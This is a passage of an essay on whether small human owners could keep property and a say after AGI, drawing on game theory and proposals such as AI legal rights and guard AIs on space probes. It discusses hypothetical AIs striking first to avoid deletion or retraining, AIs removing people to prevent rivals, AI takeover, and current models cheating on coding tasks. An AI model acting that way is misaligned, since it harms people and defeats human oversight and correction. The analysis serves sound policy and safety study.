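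If humans held the power, a few generous ones might be enough to provide for people with a small share. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the rich could easily give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take about 16 doublings, or four years if wealth doubled every three months. But the essay also warns that the powerful would have less incentive to care about people in such a world.

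### Whether ownership would survive

Some people expect property law to protect small owners. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that everyone's share of wealth would stay fixed. AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could get rich through talent. Equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same rate of return, so a small share would neither grow nor shrink.

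The advisers might not be equally good, though. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* expects those who can spend the most on computing to have the greatest cognitive abilities. Large fortunes already earn higher returns. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. If the rich owner's wealth grew 1% faster each year than the small owner's, the small owner's wealth relative to the rich owner's would halve in 70 years and shrink about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years.

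Optimists about property rights point out that AI companies today publish rules for their models' behavior and train the models to follow them, and that these rules generally favor obeying the law. If such training worked on far more capable systems, courts and bank accounts could keep working after transformative AI arrives. Anyone who wanted to seize everything would have to change the rules without colleagues, rival companies or the government stopping them.

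Skeptics answer that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so the training has not fully worked. They also doubt that it would protect shareholders, who have no direct way to influence an AI's values. Whoever writes the rules has that influence and might not want to share. Even an AI that never broke the law could persuade people to sign away what they owned. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) also argues that people would not by default stay secure by living off their investments in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start.

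Respect for property does not always need a government. Wolf packs, for example, keep to territories with surprisingly sharp borders. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied a game in which two animals want the same territory, worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Suppose animals treat whoever arrived first as the owner and fight only to defend what they own. An intruder that fights anyway has an even chance of winning, so it gains (V − C)/2 on average. This is negative when C is larger than V, so the intruder does better to walk away.

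AIs of similar strength might respect one another's claims for the same reason. But in a fight with an ordinary person, an AI's C could be close to zero. The convention would then protect people only if an AI that robbed them lost the trust of other AIs. Large companies put up with lawsuits from ordinary customers partly because they rely on the same courts. AIs, however, could have one set of rules for each other and another for people, just as people respect each other's contracts but ignore the boundaries dogs mark on trees.

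### Survival without influence

Goodwill might keep people alive and comfortable but leave them with no say in anything that matters. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts this outcome if AI development continues on its current path. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people with a tiny share could never grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs. In the very distant future, as stars burned out, a small share would also mean a shorter life.

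*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The epilogue lets people sell their claims to space, so people who were already rich end up with far more galaxies than others. Critics object that usable energy determines how long anyone can live, so the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of 1,000. They add that poor people in rich countries still die from homelessness and rationed medicine, even though famine disappeared there long ago.

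How serious this is depends on what people want to become. At 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses, the energy from 240,000 Sun-like stars would last about 10⁴⁰ years if people could store it. A mind that used a whole star's output would use up the same supply in 2.4 × 10¹⁵ years. The shortage therefore matters little to someone who wants to remain human and doesn't care about such a distant future, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to keep growing. Unlike the other dangers, it would arrive even if nobody ever attacked.

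### Why someone might remove a harmless neighbor

Even if a small owner has little worth taking, an attacker may have reason to remove them to prevent a future threat. A person with a few stars, or even a good laboratory, might build an AI that outgrows everyone else's, and whoever owned nearly everything would have the most to lose if that happened.

Rich countries could fear that poorer ones will become threats. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone argues that economic power on Earth is useful partly for keeping others out of space, where they could build a Dyson swarm. On that reasoning, a leading country might block a weaker rival's first asteroid mine even if the mine posed no threat yet.

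AIs could have the same motive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that protecting people becomes a small burden for AIs only when they have a large enough lead to handle any danger people might pose later. Before then, influential AIs might try to stop the development of more capable ones until somebody knew how to make them safe, and people who wanted to keep building would be in their way. One commenter finds this unlikely and expects AIs to speed up development.

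To a powerful party, even a small chance that small owners create a rival can matter more than everything they own. Suppose they hold a millionth of all resources and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of building an AI that takes the rest. If removing them would use no resources, a powerful party that leaves them alone gives up about 0.1% of all resources on average, nearly all of it because of the possible rival. Now suppose it can monitor them using one ten-millionth of all resources, and that monitoring cuts the chance of a rival to one in a billion. By sparing them, it then gives up only about 0.00011% on average, or about 900 times less. A party with slight goodwill might therefore spare people it could monitor and remove the same people if it couldn't.

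### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could reduce the danger of a first strike by giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations have. They consider human-level AIs whose goals differ from their owners'. The law treats such an AI as property, so its owner can delete or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to disable people before they do. Salib and Goldstein count either step as an attack, and give the two sides these payoffs:

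| | People leave AIs alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave people alone** | 3,000 each | AIs 0, people 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | AIs 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

Some obvious remedies may not prevent an attack. Threatening to punish an AI does little to deter it if it already expects people to delete it. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

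A ban on deleting AIs works only with the right payoffs. It would make people share some of the 5,000 they get from a one-sided attack with AIs that obey. If people give up 1,500, the AIs get more than the 1,000 they could expect from war, and people keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, people could not give the AIs 1,000 and still keep 3,000. People also could not prove that they would continue to honor the ban.

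Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for example. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

Peace still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack first. If peaceful trade is worth P to each side in total, keeping the peace is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will do so is above 1,000/(P − 4,000):

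| Number of trades expected | Total value to each side | Confidence needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,667 | 14,000 | 10% |

This is one reason to grant the rights early, as Salib and Goldstein recommend. If people gave up some control over AIs while they could still dominate them, later AIs would have better evidence that people meant to cooperate.

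Salib and Goldstein don't discount future gains, and write that discounting would generally just mean that peace required more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each trade had a 1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth only about 300 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. Future trade would be worth more than 5,000 only if the chance were below 0.06%. In their model, the prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become.

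Trade could end if people had nothing left to offer. Salib and Goldstein think human work might stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. But AIs can copy themselves, so they may never be short of time as the lawyer is. If they were short of energy, they might prefer to use the energy people needed to live.

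There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. But in both cases the parties were human, and neither could cheaply replace everything the other did.

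Legal rights could also help AIs become dangerous by letting them earn money for weapons or better hardware. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. They accept that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and needed nothing from them. Legal rights for AIs would therefore mainly help small owners through the early period, when both sides are strong enough to fear each other.

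### Larger shares, pooled defense or a say over the rules

Small owners could ask for more resources, join a common defense, or insist on a say over whoever enforces the rules:

| Response | What it would cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share for each person | Equal shares would take a million times the resources of the small-share bargain. | One person still could not hold off everyone else unless θ were about 10⁻¹⁰ or less. |
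| Pooled defense | Each member would pay about 1% of its holdings if θ is 1 and nobody owns more than 1% of everything. | It fails if one owner becomes too strong or rich members refuse to help. |
| A guaranteed say over enforcement | It would take few resources, but the powerful would give up some control. | The enforcer might ignore it. |

Larger shares would help most if people pooled them. If people together held 1% of everything, they could withstand all other owners at a θ of about 0.01, compared with about 10⁻⁶ if they held a millionth. But others would have to give up 10,000 times as much, and might worry more about what people would build.

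People might also sell their shares too cheaply. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. Some critics of *AI 2040* would therefore ban the sale of claims to space, though a ban would also prevent trades that benefit both sides. Others would distribute resources gradually, perhaps 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, which would leave time to correct mistakes. If each new person received a share, someone could collect more by copying themselves, so the rules would have to count all the copies as one person.

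Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a form of pooled defense that would work across long distances. Every probe leaving the Solar System would have to carry an AI guard, much like a copy of a treaty AI, strong enough to defeat anyone in the colony the probe founded. The guard would stop the colony from seizing other people's stars or launching probes without guards of their own. It could also watch for new AIs that might overpower it, which would give powerful owners less reason to remove weaker owners.

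People would have to delay settlement until they agreed on the guards' rules, and then accept extensive surveillance. They would also have to decide how many guard designs to use. Identical guards would share any flaw, as copies of a treaty AI would. But if 100 independent designs each had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was flawed. Using many designs would be better if a flaw endangered only one region, but worse if a single unguarded colony could destroy everyone. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless developers could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

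Giving small owners a say over enforcement would address this danger directly. Forethought suggests that the guards could change their rules after a vote, but ordinary voting might not protect small owners for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI can weaken voting and consumer choice as it replaces human labor and thinking. Governments that no longer need people as workers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them. The rich might also create new voters. If every digital mind had a vote, someone who made 9 billion copies of themselves could outvote everyone now alive.

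A fixed veto would be harder to dilute, because existing people could keep it however many new minds appeared. It could cover any change that would let the enforcer take their property, harm them or end their veto. However, a mistake in the protected rules would be hard to correct. The parties would also need to decide what happens when they cannot agree. On Earth, everyone might keep what they already own, but unclaimed galaxies have no such obvious default.

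A common enforcer with a narrow veto looks better for small owners than a larger share alone, because it would take few resources and could protect people who could never win a war. The veto would have to be built into the enforcer from the start. People can demand this arrangement while AI companies and governments still depend on their work, taxes and consent, but they may have nothing to bargain with once AI has replaced them.
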